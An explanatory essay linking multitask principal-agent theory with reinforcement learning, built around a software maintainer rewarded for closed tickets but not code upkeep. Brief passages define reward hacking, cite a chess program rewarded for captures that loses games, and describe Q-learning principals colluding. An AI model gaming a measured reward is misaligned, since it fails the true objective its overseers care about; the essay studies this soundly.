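# Incentives for several tasks when the true goal is only partly measured: principal-agent theory and reinforcement learning

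## Principals, agents, measures and Markov decision processes

Principal-agent theory studies what happens when one party, such as a manager or a client, pays another, such as an employee or a lawyer, to act for it and cannot see everything the other does. The early models, most of them from the 1970s, had a single kind of effort, and the problem was how to get enough of it. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes how economists then began to study how a worker divides effort among several tasks, because real jobs combine tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that are hard to measure. Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991.

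Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, has a similar problem. Its programs learn to act by maximising a numerical reward, but a person has to specify that reward and may leave out part of what they want. Researchers have recently begun to combine the two fields, replacing hand-set rewards with contracts, and the worker, the employer or both with learning programs.

### One job with two tasks

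For example, a small software company has an owner and a maintainer. The maintainer spends part of her week closing tickets, which are bug reports and requests from users, and the tracking system counts every ticket she closes. She spends the rest of her time on upkeep, which means untangling old code, updating libraries and writing tests. The owner wants both kinds of work, but upkeep barely affects any number the owner looks at, at least for some months.

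In principal-agent theory, the owner is the *principal*, who wants the work done and sets the rewards. The maintainer is the *agent*, who chooses how to act in response to those rewards. How she splits her week is a *hidden action*. The owner cannot observe it, or can only do so by reading every change to the code, so he cannot pay for it directly. His *true objective* is everything he values, including satisfied users this month and code that somebody can still modify in three years. If he pays her for each ticket she closes, the ticket count is his *surrogate objective*, the measured quantity he rewards in place of the true one.

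A *contract* is a rule, set in advance, that determines what the agent receives for each observable outcome. A flat monthly wage is a contract. Ten dollars per ticket is a *linear contract*, because it pays a fixed rate per unit of the measure. The maintainer responds to a contract by choosing the action that leaves her best off after subtracting the cost of her effort. Economists call this action her *best response*, and they call a contract "incentive compatible" with any action that is a best response to it.

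*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small numerical example of this. We can restate it with the maintainer as the agent and a single release of the software as the job. She can do nothing at no cost, a quick job at a cost of 1, or a thorough job at a cost of 2. The release is useless, passable or excellent, which is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the owner. Doing nothing always produces a useless release. A quick job is equally likely to produce a passable or an excellent one. A thorough job produces an excellent one with probability 5/6 and a passable one with probability 1/6. The owner sees the release but not her work.

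Suppose the owner offers 1 for a passable release and 3 for an excellent one. The quick job then earns her 2 on average and leaves her 1 after costs, while the thorough job earns 8/3 and leaves her 2/3. She does the quick job, and the owner keeps 2 on average. If he pays only for an excellent release, still at 3, both jobs leave her 1/2. By the usual convention, ties are settled in the principal's favour, so she does the thorough job and the owner keeps 3.5 on average. He pays her an average of 2.5 instead of 2, but the release's average value to him rises from 4 to 6. Dropping the payment for a passable release steers her to the thorough job because the quick job is more likely to produce a passable release. A linear contract, which here would give her a fixed share of the release's value, can bring him at most 3.

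Two further conditions restrict what he may offer. Under the *participation condition*, which many authors call individual rationality, the contract must leave the agent at least as well off as she would be elsewhere. Under *limited liability*, the agent never has to pay the principal. Holmström points out that if an agent does not mind risk, the principal can in effect rent her the whole business for a fixed sum, and she then works exactly as hard as is efficient because she keeps all the proceeds. In a bad month, though, she would owe the principal money. Few maintainers could sign such a deal, and limited liability rules it out.

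The release example, like most models of its kind, conveniently assumes that the owner observes the outcome he cares about and that only the action behind it is hidden. Incentives are harder to design for the maintainer's actual job because part of the outcome is also unmeasured, so how well they work depends heavily on the quality of the measure.

*Noise* is random variation in a measure that the agent does not control. For example, a popular new feature may bring in many easy tickets and raise the count regardless of what the maintainer does. *Distortion* is the difference between the mix of effort a measure rewards and the mix the principal wants. Even a perfectly accurate ticket count can be distorted, because it omits upkeep.

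### Choices that change later choices

The contract for a release ends when the release is out. This models upkeep poorly, because most of upkeep's benefit comes later, through the condition of the code when the maintainer closes next month's tickets. The standard model for repeated choices like these is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which each action yields a reward and also changes the next situation.

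An MDP has a set of *states*, here clean code and tangled code, and a set of *actions*, here a week on tickets and a week on upkeep. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. Each step yields a *reward*, which for now is the number of tickets closed. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A reward one week further off is worth γ times as much. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "do upkeep whenever the code is tangled". A policy's *value function* gives the expected total discounted reward from each state onward under that policy.

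The word "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018) treats this as a requirement on how the modeller defines the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. A state defined only as "clean or tangled" would not meet this requirement if, for example, the next state or reward also depended on whether the one colleague who understood the payment module had left.

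Values in an MDP obey a rule known as the Bellman equation. In words, the value of a state is the reward expected from the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. Write r(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that s′ comes next, and π(s) for the action the policy prescribes. Then, summing over all possible next states s′,

v(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′).

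The best policy satisfies the same equation with the best action in place of the prescribed one:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

In an invented example, a week spent on tickets closes 10 of them if the code is clean and 4 if it is tangled. After such a week, clean code has an even chance of becoming tangled, and tangled code stays tangled. A week of upkeep closes no tickets and leaves the code clean. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If the maintainer starts with tangled code and only ever closes tickets, the value is 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. If she instead does upkeep whenever the code is tangled, the two Bellman equations give about 69 for clean code and 62 for tangled code. Upkeep gives the much higher value, although nobody pays for it, because she can close more tickets later when the code is clean.

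That result depends on how much weight the maintainer gives to future rewards. With these numbers the two policies tie at γ = 0.5, and below that the maintainer does better to leave the code tangled. Someone who expects to change jobs soon is in roughly that position. The result also depends on upkeep eventually affecting tickets. A security hole that no user ever reports is left out of the sum at any discount factor.

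### Finding a policy by trial

The calculation above needed the transition probabilities and the rewards, which are often unknown. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand (2025) distinguishes two senses of "reinforcement learning": the problem of how to act to maximize long-term performance, and the family of computational methods for solving it. Most of these methods find a good policy by trying actions and learning from the rewards that follow.

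Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the usual example. The program keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a state s′, the program shifts the entry part of the way towards what it has just seen:

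Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The step size α sets how far an entry moves toward its target. Suppose α is 0.1, the entry for upkeep in tangled code is 0, and the highest entry for clean code is 50. A week of upkeep brings no reward but leads to clean code. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 50 = 45, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 4.5. Upkeep therefore gains credit in a week with no closed tickets, and further trials raise its entry closer to the target.

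Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the correct values. The main condition, given in the textbook's chapter on the method, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, is that every pair of state and action must keep getting updated, so the program must go on trying actions that look poor. The step sizes must also shrink at a suitable rate. The values are correct for the reward the program receives, even if that reward is a poor measure of the true goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

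### The learner as agent and as principal

Reinforcement learning has two roles in incentive problems, one of which is to describe the agent. Adding a contract's payments to the maintainer's rewards and subtracting the cost of her effort gives her an MDP of her own, and a learning program in her position will show what behaviour the contract eventually produces. This description is close to literal for an AI system that developers train on rewards, but for a person it is a model, and perhaps a crude one.

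An agent may learn a wrong model of its environment, and it then chooses its best response according to that model. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows the true transition probabilities and an agent who plans with wrong ones. In simulations on small random MDPs, the principal promised this agent more than it would have promised a well-informed one but paid out less, and the agent received less than it had expected. A maintainer who wrongly believes that tangled code improves by itself would need a different incentive from a colleague who knows it does not.

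The principal can also be the reinforcement learner, trying out contracts and keeping what works. *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025) describes an outer problem of choosing the contract terms and, nested inside it, an inner problem of finding the agent's best response to them. Any change in the terms affects the principal directly, through what he pays, and indirectly, through what the agent then does.

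When the principal and the agent both learn, each has to adapt to the other's changing policy. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) address this problem in what they call a principal-agent MDP, where the principal offers a contract at every step and the agent picks hidden actions. When one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary MDP, so the researchers improve the two policies in turn, using Q-learning for both.

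A learning principal still has a measurement problem, because it needs a reward too. In the model of Ivanov and colleagues, that reward depends on outcomes the principal can observe. The same is true in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), where the principal observes the quality of the finished work, while the agent conceals which language model it used and how much computation it spent. These methods deal with hidden actions rather than unmeasured outcomes. If the owner gave such a program the ticket count as its reward, it would look for the contract that yields the most tickets for the money, and upkeep would not improve.

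### What kinds of evidence there are

Some of the research on these questions consists of proofs. A small example is the proof that no linear contract brings the owner more than 3 from the release. The result is certain for those numbers, but it doesn't show whether a given company's numbers are similar.

Statistical guarantees are also theorems, but they concern a principal who starts out ignorant and learns from data. They usually limit *regret*, the total payoff lost while learning, compared with using the best contract from the start. Dütting and colleagues report such a guarantee for linear contracts offered to a stream of unknown agents. Over S rounds, regret can be kept from growing faster than about S to the power 2/3, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. These bounds count only the payoff the principal observes, so regret leaves out any value missing from the data.

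*Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract* (Qi, 2023) uses simulations because a system of several learning programs that adapt to one another is currently too complex for exact formulas. Two principals and one agent all use Q-learning, and when the principals' profits are closely aligned, they gradually begin to collude at the agent's expense. A simulation can show that this happens under the stated rules, but how far the result generalizes depends on the programmer's choices, including details such as the step size.

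Laboratory studies and studies of records from firms and public services test whether people behave as the models predict. They can also detect motives that the models leave out, such as pride in clean code. Neglected tasks are harder to study. To show that upkeep suffered, a researcher has to find a measure of it, often one the employer never had, and the finding applies mainly to that workplace.

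An experimenter has more control with AI models because she can write the surrogate, keep a separate test of the true objective, and read a record of every action. She can therefore detect *reward hacking*, which is scoring well on the surrogate in a way that fails the true objective, and trace it to a particular reward. Such an experiment doesn't establish how often reward hacking would occur in another model or under other training. Some studies fall into more than one category. Sreenivas and Larson measured how the accuracy of real language models rises with the computation spent, but the principal and agent in their experiment were simple trial-and-error algorithms choosing points on those curves. Both algorithms settled close to the theoretical optimum. This is evidence about how those algorithms behave in a realistic setting, but little evidence about how a language model would respond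 if offered the contract.

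## Theory: paying for several tasks measured with different precision

Most employees earn a fixed wage, even when their employer can measure part of their work well. Single-task models explain this poorly, because they imply that pay should nearly always depend partly on a usable measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) looked for the explanation in the worker's other tasks. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics preferred a flat wage because they expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. The model gives conditions under which the critics are right. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, applies it to AI alignment.

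### Pay, risk and the division of effort

Let t₁ be the attention the maintainer gives to tickets and t₂ the attention she gives to upkeep. Her efforts are worth B(t₁, t₂) to the owner and cost her C(t₁, t₂), both in money. The owner sees only two measures, x₁ = t₁ + ε₁ and x₂ = t₂ + ε₂. They might be the ticket count and a reviewer's score for the state of the code. The ε terms are noise, normally distributed around zero with variances σ₁² and σ₂², and for simplicity independent of each other. The contract is linear, with a rate for each measure and a fixed wage f:

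w = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + f.

The maintainer dislikes risk. Holmström and Milgrom give her an exponential utility function, −e^(−ry), where y is her pay minus the cost of her effort and r measures her risk aversion. With this function and normal noise, a risky income is worth exactly its mean minus ½r times its variance. Economists call the result her *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum she would accept in its place. If r = 1, pay that averages 10 with a variance of 4 is worth 8 to her. Under the contract above, her certainty equivalent is

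a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + f − C(t₁, t₂) − ½r(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²).

The risk term at the end does not depend on her effort, so she can ignore it when she plans her week. She increases each effort until the last unit costs her as much as it pays:

a₁ = C₁ and a₂ = C₂.

Here C₁ is the marginal cost of ticket work, the derivative of C with respect to t₁. Two subscripts mark a second derivative. The important one is C₁₂, which is how much extra ticket work raises the marginal cost of upkeep. If it is positive, the tasks are *substitutes* in her costs, because after a day of tickets she has less energy for refactoring. If it is negative, they are *complements*, perhaps because she has to read a module to fix a bug and can then tidy it easily.

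### The best rates

The owner does not mind risk, and he keeps B minus what he pays. Adding his payoff to her certainty equivalent cancels the wages and leaves their joint surplus,

B − C − ½r(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²).

The fixed wage has dropped out because it only divides the surplus. The owner can set it so that she is just willing to take the job, so the rates that maximise the joint surplus are also the best ones for him.

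Suppose he wants one more unit of ticket effort and no change in upkeep. By the maintainer's two conditions, he has to raise a₁ by C₁₁ and a₂ by C₁₂. The extra unit adds B₁ − C₁ to the surplus, and the higher rates add r(σ₁²C₁₁a₁ + σ₂²C₁₂a₂) to the cost of risk. At the optimum these amounts are equal. Since C₁ = a₁, and since the same reasoning holds for upkeep, the best rates solve

a₁ = B₁ − r(σ₁²C₁₁a₁ + σ₂²C₁₂a₂)

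a₂ = B₂ − r(σ₁²C₁₂a₁ + σ₂²C₂₂a₂).

When C₁₂ = 0 the equations separate, and a₁ = B₁ / (1 + rσ₁²C₁₁). The owner pays the full marginal value of ticket work if the maintainer is indifferent to risk or the count has no noise, and he pays less as her risk aversion or the noise grows. He also pays less when C₁₁ is large, because her effort then responds weakly to money.

When the tasks are substitutes, the precision of one measure affects the rate on the other. Suppose B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂, r and σ₁² are all 1, and C₁₂ is 0.5. If the upkeep score also has a noise variance of 1, both rates are 0.4. If its variance is 4, the rate on upkeep drops to about 0.17 and the rate on tickets to about 0.33, even though the ticket count is as accurate as before. The rate on upkeep drops because a strong reward for it would now be too risky for her, and the rate on tickets drops because a strong reward for tickets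 would draw her away from upkeep.

Interactions in the owner's benefit have no such term. Closed tickets may well be worth more to him when the code is clean, but this matters only through B₁ and B₂.

### When nobody can measure upkeep

Without the upkeep score, a₂ = 0 and the maintainer's second condition becomes C₂ = 0, so she does upkeep until a little more would be a burden. When the tasks compete, she does any upkeep at all only if she is willing to do some of it without pay. Holmström and Milgrom likewise assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without being paid for it.

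If her ticket effort rises by one unit, C₂ = 0 must still hold afterwards, so her upkeep changes by −C₁₂/C₂₂. To get that unit, the owner has to raise a₁ by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂. He gains B₁ from the tickets and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ in upkeep. Her cost of effort rises by a₁, because at C₂ = 0 a small change in upkeep costs her nothing. The cost of risk rises by rσ₁²a₁(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂). Setting gains equal to costs gives

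a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The numerator is the value of a unit of ticket work minus the value of the upkeep it displaces. The denominator discounts this value for risk. With B₁, C₁₁, C₂₂, r and σ₁² all set to 1, the results for four cases are as follows.

| Relation between the tasks | C₁₂ | B₂ | Numerator | Denominator | Rate on tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
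| Substitutes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Substitutes, upkeep worth twice as much | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |

With independent tasks, ticket pay does not affect upkeep, so the rate is 0.5, as in the one-task case. With substitutes, each unit of ticket effort displaces half a unit of upkeep, which halves its net value to the owner. The rate falls by a little less than half because the denominator also shrinks: a maintainer who can cut back on upkeep shifts to tickets more readily, so a given increase in ticket effort requires a smaller increase in risky pay. With complements, each unit of ticket effort adds half a unit of upkeep, and the owner uses the ticket rate to encourage both. In the last row, the displaced half unit of upkeep is worth 1, the same as the ticket work, so the owner does best to pay nothing per ticket.

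In the substitutes row, if the cost function is such that she would put two-thirds of a unit of effort into each task unpaid, a rate of 0.29 raises her ticket effort to 1.05 and lowers her upkeep effort to 0.48. The joint surplus rises from 2 to about 2.10. An owner who overlooked the interaction between the tasks and paid the one-task rate of 0.5 would get a surplus of about 2.04, losing more than half of the gain from the 0.29 rate.

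A more accurate ticket count would be of limited help to him, because noise appears only in the formula's denominator. Even with a perfectly accurate count, the rate for substitutes is 0.5 instead of the full value of 1, and the rate in the last row stays at zero. If upkeep were worth still more, the formula would give a negative rate, which means a deduction for each ticket closed. The maintainer could avoid the deduction by leaving finished tickets open. Holmström and Milgrom note that when an agent can lower the measure at no cost, the best rate in such a case is zero, even if the measure is perfectly reliable.

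### From a low rate to a fixed wage

In much of their paper, Holmström and Milgrom go further and assume that the cost depends only on total attention, t₁ + t₂, not on how the agent divides it between the tasks. She then gives all her paid effort to the task with the higher rate. If the principal wants both tasks done, the rates have to be equal, and if he cannot measure one of the tasks, both rates have to be zero.

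Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner could offer a bonus for finishing on time, but home contracts rarely include one, even though commercial builders often work under such clauses. Suppose that courtesy and attention to detail can't be measured, and that the job is worthless without them. Suppose also that the contractor is willing to supply some total amount of attention without extra pay. On a flat fee, he supplies that amount and divides it as the homeowner asks, because he has no reason to prefer a different division. With any bonus for speed, he puts all his attention into speed, which makes the job worthless. With a penalty for speed, he neglects the schedule entirely and works less in total. The flat fee is therefore best for the homeowner, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge another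 possible reason these bonuses are rare, which is that homeowners often change the design midway, and this would void a deadline anyway.

The flat fee works because the agent is willing to put in effort. The textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) separates the cases with two small models. In one, the agent has a fixed amount of time and can only choose how to divide it between two tasks. On a flat wage he splits it evenly, since each task becomes more burdensome the longer he spends on it. If an hour of the unmeasured task is worth twice an hour of the measured one, he should ideally spend a quarter of his time on the measured task and three quarters on the unmeasured one, so an even split already puts too much time into the measured task. A linear contract could correct this only with a negative rate on the measured task.

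In Rasmusen's other model the agent can also shirk. A flat wage then produces no work on either task. Strong pay for the measured task does no harm, because the agent would not have worked on the unmeasured task anyway, and the principal may do best to treat the job as if it had one task. The principal can still get the neglected work done by inspecting the agent at random and basing pay on what the agent is doing at the time, if inspection is cheap enough.

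The same holds for the maintainer. If she did no upkeep without pay, the rate for substitutes would rise from 0.29 back to 0.5, because there would be no unpaid upkeep to protect. The rate for complements would stay at 0.86, because ticket work would still lead to upkeep. So the case for weak incentives depends on both the tasks competing for her effort and her doing some upkeep without pay. An employer considering cutting a bonus has to know whether his staff would do some of the unrewarded work anyway.

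Even where both hold, fixed wages may have other causes. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2025) explains that performance pay is rare because employers have other ways to reward workers. A firm can give or withhold promotions and perks, and its best scheme may use these more than bonuses.

### Why the pay is linear

A nonlinear contract could steer Rasmusen's first agent perfectly. The principal pays the full wage if measured output is exactly at the target and nothing otherwise, so the agent loses the wage by producing too much as well as too little. That model has no noise. Noise makes it harder to choose the contract's shape, and Holmström recounts an awkward result by the economist James Mirrlees. When output is effort plus normally distributed noise, the principal can pay a fixed wage unless output falls below a very low cutoff, and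 punish the agent severely if it does. Output that low is overwhelming evidence of slacking, so a diligent agent almost never suffers the punishment. By lowering the cutoff and increasing the punishment, the principal can get as close as he likes to the outcome he would reach if he could see effort directly.

No employer pays like this. The scheme requires unlimited punishments, which limited liability forbids, exact knowledge of the noise, and an agent who chooses her effort once without checking her results along the way. A salesperson with a monthly target does check, and if she has already met it or has no hope of meeting it, she holds back orders to get a start on next month. With a constant commission rate she has no reason to do this, because one more sale always pays the same.

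Holmström and Milgrom had formalized this observation in a 1987 theorem. In their model, the agent adjusts effort continuously while watching results accumulate. If the agent has exponential utility and the cost of effort is measured in money, the best of all possible contracts is linear in the final total, and the agent's best effort is constant. The simple model, in which the agent chooses effort once and pay is linear, has the same solution. They consider this model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and acknowledge that they apply it beyond that.

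Other work defends linear pay by how well it does in the worst case. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes the main result, which Gabriel Carroll published in 2015. The principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and wants the highest profit he can guarantee. A contract that pays the agent a fixed share of output achieves this. If the share is one quarter, the principal keeps three dollars for every dollar the agent receives, so an unknown action that is good for the agent is also good for the principal. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with different mathematics. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) extends the result to several observable outcomes, showing that the best contract without randomness is again linear if there is a lower limit on what actions cost.

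These worst-case results do not support paying by the ticket. Carroll's argument and the extension to several outcomes both let the contract depend on the principal's own earnings, which ties his payoff to the agent's. Paying per ticket ties the maintainer's pay to a surrogate, so an action the owner has not thought of, such as closing tickets unread, can raise the maintainer's pay at the owner's expense. The 1987 theorem does not require a contract that can depend on the principal's earnings, but it does require exponential utility and normal noise.

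### Separate jobs, ownership and limits on outside work

An owner who cannot measure upkeep has options besides lowering the ticket rate. If he employs two maintainers, he can give one all the tickets and the other all the upkeep. He can then give the ticket specialist strong incentives, since she has no upkeep to neglect.

Holmström and Milgrom prove a general version of this for two identical workers and many small tasks. No task should be shared, because both workers would bear the risk in its measure and the principal would have to compensate both for it. Although the workers are identical, one should get all the tasks that are hard to measure relative to the attention they need, and the other should get the rest. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks has lower incentive rates and a lighter workload.

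The theorem assumes that the principal can divide the work however he likes, which is difficult in practice. A ticket specialist in a hurry can close a bug with a patch that tangles the code, leaving her colleague to clean it up. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that output and quality often cannot be separated, and that their model caricatures how firms group tasks into jobs. The model also assumes that measurement errors are independent. When they are correlated, the principal has another reason to split tasks, because he can compare the two workers.

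Ownership can also be used to change incentives. Upkeep preserves an asset, the code, whose value is hard to assess. If the maintainer owned the code and licensed it to the company, she would receive the benefits of upkeep. She might then spend too much time on upkeep and too little on tickets, so the company would have to pay well for tickets to keep the balance. Holmström and Milgrom show that in this situation employees should get a flat wage and independent contractors should get strong incentives. Employment becomes the better choice as risk aversion grows or as either the output measure or the asset's value becomes noisier. They cite sales forces and fast-food franchises that fit this pattern.

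The owner can also restrict what else she does with her time. Suppose an hour of her work for him is worth 1 to him, he pays her at rate a, and she has a side project. She works on the project until another hour of it is worth only a to her. If he forbids the project, she spends all of those hours on his work instead, because her total working time depends only on a. So he should allow the project if the hours she would choose to spend on it are worth more than 1 each on average.

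Suppose τ hours on the project are worth 1.5τ − ½τ² to her. At a rate of 0.8 she spends 0.7 hours on it, worth an average of 1.15 an hour, and he should allow it. At a rate of 0.3 she spends 1.2 hours on it, worth an average of 0.9 an hour, and he should forbid it. The dividing line is a rate of 0.5. He benefits from allowing a valuable project because he can then offer a lower fixed wage. In general, the weaker the incentives, the more outside activities the principal should rule out. The choice depends on how much time an activity would absorb at that rate, so even a very valuable project can be one to forbid. Holmström and Milgrom offer this as an explanation of bureaucracy. Where performance is hard to measure, pay is flat, and rules partly replace incentive pay.

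### Keeping the weights secret

So far the owner has known the maintainer's effort costs. But he may not know which task she finds easier, and she can exploit that. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies this case when both tasks are measured. Half of the agents find the first task easier and half the second, and for each agent the harder task costs λ times as much per unit of effort. The principal wants each agent to balance effort between the two tasks.

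If the principal pays both measures at the same rate, every agent works only on the task she finds easier. To get a ticket-lover to do upkeep as well, he would have to pay λ times as much for upkeep, but an upkeep-lover would gladly take that contract and do only upkeep. Ederer and colleagues prove that even letting agents choose from a menu of openly announced linear contracts cannot get both types to work on both tasks.

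Their alternative is a coin toss. The principal announces that one measure will count at a rate β and the other at a lower rate kβ, and that he will draw lots to decide which is which after the agent has done the work. An agent who dislikes risk protects herself by working on both. When she does, the gap between her efforts satisfies

exp[rβ(1 − k) × gap] = (λ − k) / (1 − kλ).

Suppose λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0, so that only the measure drawn affects pay. With r = 1, the agent puts about 0.31 into her preferred task and 0.12 into the other. With r = 3, she puts in about 0.24 and 0.18. Under an open contract, risk aversion only hurts the principal, but here it leads the agent to balance her effort between the tasks. Jeremy Bentham argued similarly in 1830 that civil service candidates who cannot predict the exam questions have to study everything.

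The lottery makes the agent's pay riskier, and the principal has to compensate her for that. Ederer and colleagues show that an open contract is better if the principal knows which task she prefers, if she finds both tasks equally easy and the errors in the two measures are less than perfectly correlated, if she is not risk-averse enough to hedge, or if his wish for balance is weaker than her preference between the tasks. The lottery is better when her preference is slight, when she is very risk-averse and the measures have little noise, or when the measurement errors are either very small or highly correlated. These results assume that pay is linear once the lottery is drawn. If the principal could use contracts of any shape, some open contract would do better than the lottery, though it might be too complicated to follow.

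Secrecy therefore solves a different problem from the one in the table above, because it requires a measure of upkeep that could count toward pay. An owner with only a ticket count has no such measure. He could pay for an occasional code audit and keep the maintainer guessing about how much it counts toward his pay, but this brings back the cost of measuring.

### Hiring someone who cares about upkeep

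Some people like clean code and would look after it unpaid. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) ask whether a firm should look for a manager who shares its priorities or one who cares more than the firm does about whatever it measures badly. In their model, the manager divides a fixed resource between two uses. She has information the firm lacks about how productive each use currently is and how each will affect the measures. She and the firm each have a preferred division, and she dislikes departing from hers.

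Strong incentives make a manager act on what she knows, which is useful when the performance measure tracks true value closely. When it tracks true value poorly, they lead her to raise the measure instead of true value. The firm therefore puts more weight on the better measure, which biases her decisions toward the task it covers. Paying more on the worse measure would correct this bias but would again encourage her to raise that measure instead of true value. A manager who personally favors the other task corrects the bias without that side effect.

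Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between measure and true value for the two uses, c the strength of the manager's attachment to her favourite division, and k the strength of the firm's. If all the underlying shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the ideal manager's favourite share for the first use is

firm's favourite share + (ρ₂ − ρ₁) / (3c + k).

Suppose the owner of the software company wants half the week spent on tickets and half on upkeep, with c = k = 1, ρ₁ = 0.9 for tickets and ρ₂ = 0.1 for upkeep. He should hire a maintainer who, left to herself, would spend only 30% of her time on tickets. Her rates would be 0.35 for tickets and 0.15 for upkeep, and she would spend exactly half her time on tickets on average. A maintainer who shared his preference would get rates of about 0.32 and 0.18, and would average 63% of her time on tickets. Hiring the maintainer who prefers upkeep lets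 him pay a higher rate for tickets, whereas Holmström and Milgrom would have him pay a lower one.

Part of that contrast comes from the set-up. Chaigneau and Sahuguet's manager only divides a fixed resource and does not need to be motivated to work, much like the agent in Rasmusen's first model. The firm should hire a manager who shares its preferences, rather than a biased one, if the manager knows nothing the firm doesn't, if both measures are unrelated to true value, or if both reveal it perfectly. Earlier research mostly favoured agents who share the organisation's mission. Canice Prendergast had already argued for biased agents, but in narrow jobs, where each task goes to someone who cares about it. Chaigneau and Sahuguet argue for them when a decision cannot be split between people.

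In their model, the firm can observe the manager's taste. When firms compete for managers with particular tastes, as in the model's extension, a candidate may gain by falsely claiming to love clean code. An owner who believed her and set the rates accordingly would strengthen the ticket incentives of someone who already prefers closing tickets.

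## Theory: when a measure rewards the wrong mix of effort

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a ticket bonus does harm because ticket work and upkeep compete for the maintainer's energy. A measure can also fail when the tasks do not compete and nobody is averse to risk. Baker (1992) showed that a contract based on something other than the principal's objective generally falls short of the best possible result, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie developed a version with several tasks in 1994. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk.

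### The angle between value and reward

The maintainer's efforts form a list e = (e₁, e₂, …), with one entry for each task. A unit of effort on task i is worth bᵢ to the owner and raises the measure by pᵢ. The owner's value is b·e = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …, and the measure is p·e plus noise with variance s². He pays a fixed wage plus a rate a per unit of the measure. Her effort costs her ½|e|², where |e|² is the sum of the squared efforts. With this cost function, the tasks are independent and equally hard, and she does none of them without pay.

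One more unit of effort on action i earns her apᵢ and costs her eᵢ, so she chooses eᵢ = apᵢ for every action, or e = ap for short. The rate determines how hard she works, but it has no effect on how she divides her effort, which always follows the proportions in p. With r for her risk aversion, the joint surplus is

a(b·p) − ½a²|p|² − ½ra²s²,

and the rate that maximises it is

a = b·p / (|p|² + rs²).

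At that rate the surplus is ½(b·p)² / (|p|² + rs²). If the owner could dictate her efforts he would choose e = b, for a surplus of ½|b|². Without noise, the contract therefore achieves the share

(b·p)² / (|b|²|p|²) = cos²θ

of the best possible surplus, where θ is the angle between b and p.

The cosine comes from Pythagoras's theorem. Without risk, the surplus from any efforts e is ½|b|² − ½|b − e|², so the owner loses half the squared distance between the efforts he gets and the efforts he wants. With a single measure, he can only induce efforts on the line through p, and the best of these is the point closest to b.

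Noise also multiplies the share by 1 / (1 + rs²/|p|²). In *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, Budde (2006) writes the surplus as the product of the best possible surplus, the squared cosine and this factor. This formula separates the loss from distortion from the loss from risk.

The three cases below have no noise. In the last, the maintainer has a third option that is pure gaming, such as splitting one job into several log entries.

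| Value b | Measure p | Best rate | Efforts | Share of best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 50% |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.6 | (1.2, 0.6) | 90% |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.67 | (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) | 67% |

In the top row, the measure is the plain ticket count. The owner pays the full value of ticket work, since a lower rate would not bring any upkeep, and he loses half the surplus because no upkeep gets done. In the middle row, the measure gives tickets twice their proper weight relative to upkeep, but he loses only a tenth of the surplus. In the bottom row, the measure weights both useful tasks correctly, but a third of the maintainer's effort goes into splitting entries. He has to compensate her for that effort too, so he lowers the rate. If he kept it at 1, he would get only half the best surplus.

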